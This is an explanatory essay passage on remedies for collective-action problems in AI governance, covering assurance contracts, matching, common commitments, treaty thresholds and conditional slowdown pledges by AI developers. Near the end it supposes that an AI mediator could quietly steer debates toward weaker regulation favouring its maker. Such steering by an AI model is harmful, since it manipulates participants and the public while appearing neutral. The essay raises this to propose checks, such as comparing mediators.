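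Some Japanese towns have since used the method in planning. In Yahaba in 2015, some residents discussed the town's future as if they were living in 2060, and made more ambitious proposals than those speaking for the present. An AI company could easily try this by having one director argue for people in 2060 before each major release, but the other directors might not listen with billions of dollars at stake. The binding votes in Hauser and colleagues' game about future generations restrained selfish players more effectively because they didn't rely on persuasion.

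### Promises that depend on others

Under an assurance contract, people pledge money towards a target and pay only if the pledges reach it. Those who are willing to contribute if others do no longer have to fear paying when too few others contribute, but they may still not bother to pledge if they expect the target to be missed.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution called a dominant assurance contract. In a version for the collective-risk game with six players, €40 each and a 90% chance of losing everything, each player could pledge exactly €20, and all six pledges would be needed. If any were missing, an outside sponsor would pay €2 to everyone who had pledged.

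| What the other five do | If a player pledges | If the player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | Keeps €20 | Expects €4 |
| At least one refuses | Expects €4, plus €2 | Expects €4 |

Pledging is better in both rows, so everyone should pledge, and the sponsor then pays nothing. Real people are less predictable, but Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021) found that refund bonuses could raise the success rate of laboratory fundraising campaigns by 50% or more.

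Matching is a simpler conditional promise. Dean Karlan and John List (2007) sent fundraising letters to 50,000 past donors of an American charity. Telling donors that their gifts would be matched increased the money received per letter by 19%. A match of three dollars for each dollar donated worked no better than a match of one dollar. The experiment involved real donations, but a donor giving $50 is under much less pressure than a company giving up its lead.

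Negotiators can also bargain over a single commitment for everyone. In the example of ten companies and a safety measure that costs 10, a company that adopts the measure alone loses 7. If one rule makes all ten adopt it, each pays 10 and receives 30, for a net gain of 20. Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) had people negotiate contributions to a public good, and found that they cooperated more when they negotiated a common commitment than when they each made their own. The common commitment helped even without enforcement, but it helped most when it was enforced. Dario Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day wait on every frontier developer, which would be a commitment of this kind.

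Some treaties already bind their members only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar threshold but was less effective, so a threshold can't make an agreement work if its members gain too little from it.

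Anthropic has offered to slow down if every rival does too, so a single refusal cancels the pledge. If each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 33% of the time, but at least four would agree 74% of the time. A threshold of four is much easier to reach, but it leaves one developer free to race ahead. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one developer could do alone.

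### What could work within a few years

The table groups the remedies by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Evidence | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Changed choices about real money, or the accuracy of real forecasts | Forecasting training, refund bonuses, matched donations, common commitments, speaking for later groups |
| Changed mainly test answers or stated opinions | Debiasing lessons, deliberative polls, AI mediation |
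| In use or on offer, without a controlled test | Future generations commissioners, Finland's committee, conditional pledges by AI developers |

Forecasting is the quickest remedy to adopt. An agency could train its analysts in an afternoon and start comparing their forecasts with those of several AI systems the same week. A citizens' panel takes a few months and could finish before Congress votes on a major bill. AI developers could draft a conditional pledge just as quickly, but they would first need assurance that it didn't break competition law, and then a way to check each other's conduct.

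Other remedies will probably arrive too late if advanced AI is only a few years away. A semester of critical thinking helps students who will become officials later. Creating a new commissioner requires a law, and the Welsh example suggests that a commissioner without a veto will mostly affect decisions that are already finely balanced.

The fast remedies mostly improve judgement and agreement. Those that get people to give something up have worked with small sums in laboratories and charity appeals, but nobody has tested them on companies with very large sums at stake.

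### Who controls the tools

AI forecasters and mediators could give the companies that build them a great deal of influence. Participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiment could reject a statement but couldn't choose one the system never proposed. All three veto players in the earlier example would accept any AI law with a strictness between 2 and 4. A mediator that always proposed 2.5 and never 3.5 would get everyone's free consent and still decide the result. If a frontier developer's model mediated a debate about regulating frontier developers, the company would have an obvious interest in the less strict law.

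Forecasts have the same problem in a less visible form, since governments that relied on the same few models would be misled by the same errors. Access to forecasts is also unequal. The Straits Times reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, which suggests that those with the most money will often see them first.

Defenders reply that this is a reason to have many tools. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a worldwide prediction network to which any person, institution or AI system could contribute. The network, which is still only a proposal, would record where each forecast came from, keep rival scenarios separate instead of averaging them, and let users challenge its picture of the future or build their own version. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it could still make everyone think alike, or fall under the control of whoever tells the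 most convincing story.

One more modest safeguard is to use open-source software that anyone can inspect, such as Polis, which Taiwan has used since the mid-2010s to find points of agreement on subjects such as Uber. Another is to compare AI mediators. A public body could give the same opinions to systems from competing companies, publish all the drafts, and let participants add a draft of their own. People could then see if one company's system kept favouring weaker rules. Human chairs and civil servants also decide which options a meeting sees, but they are harder to test for bias because nobody can run the same meeting twice.
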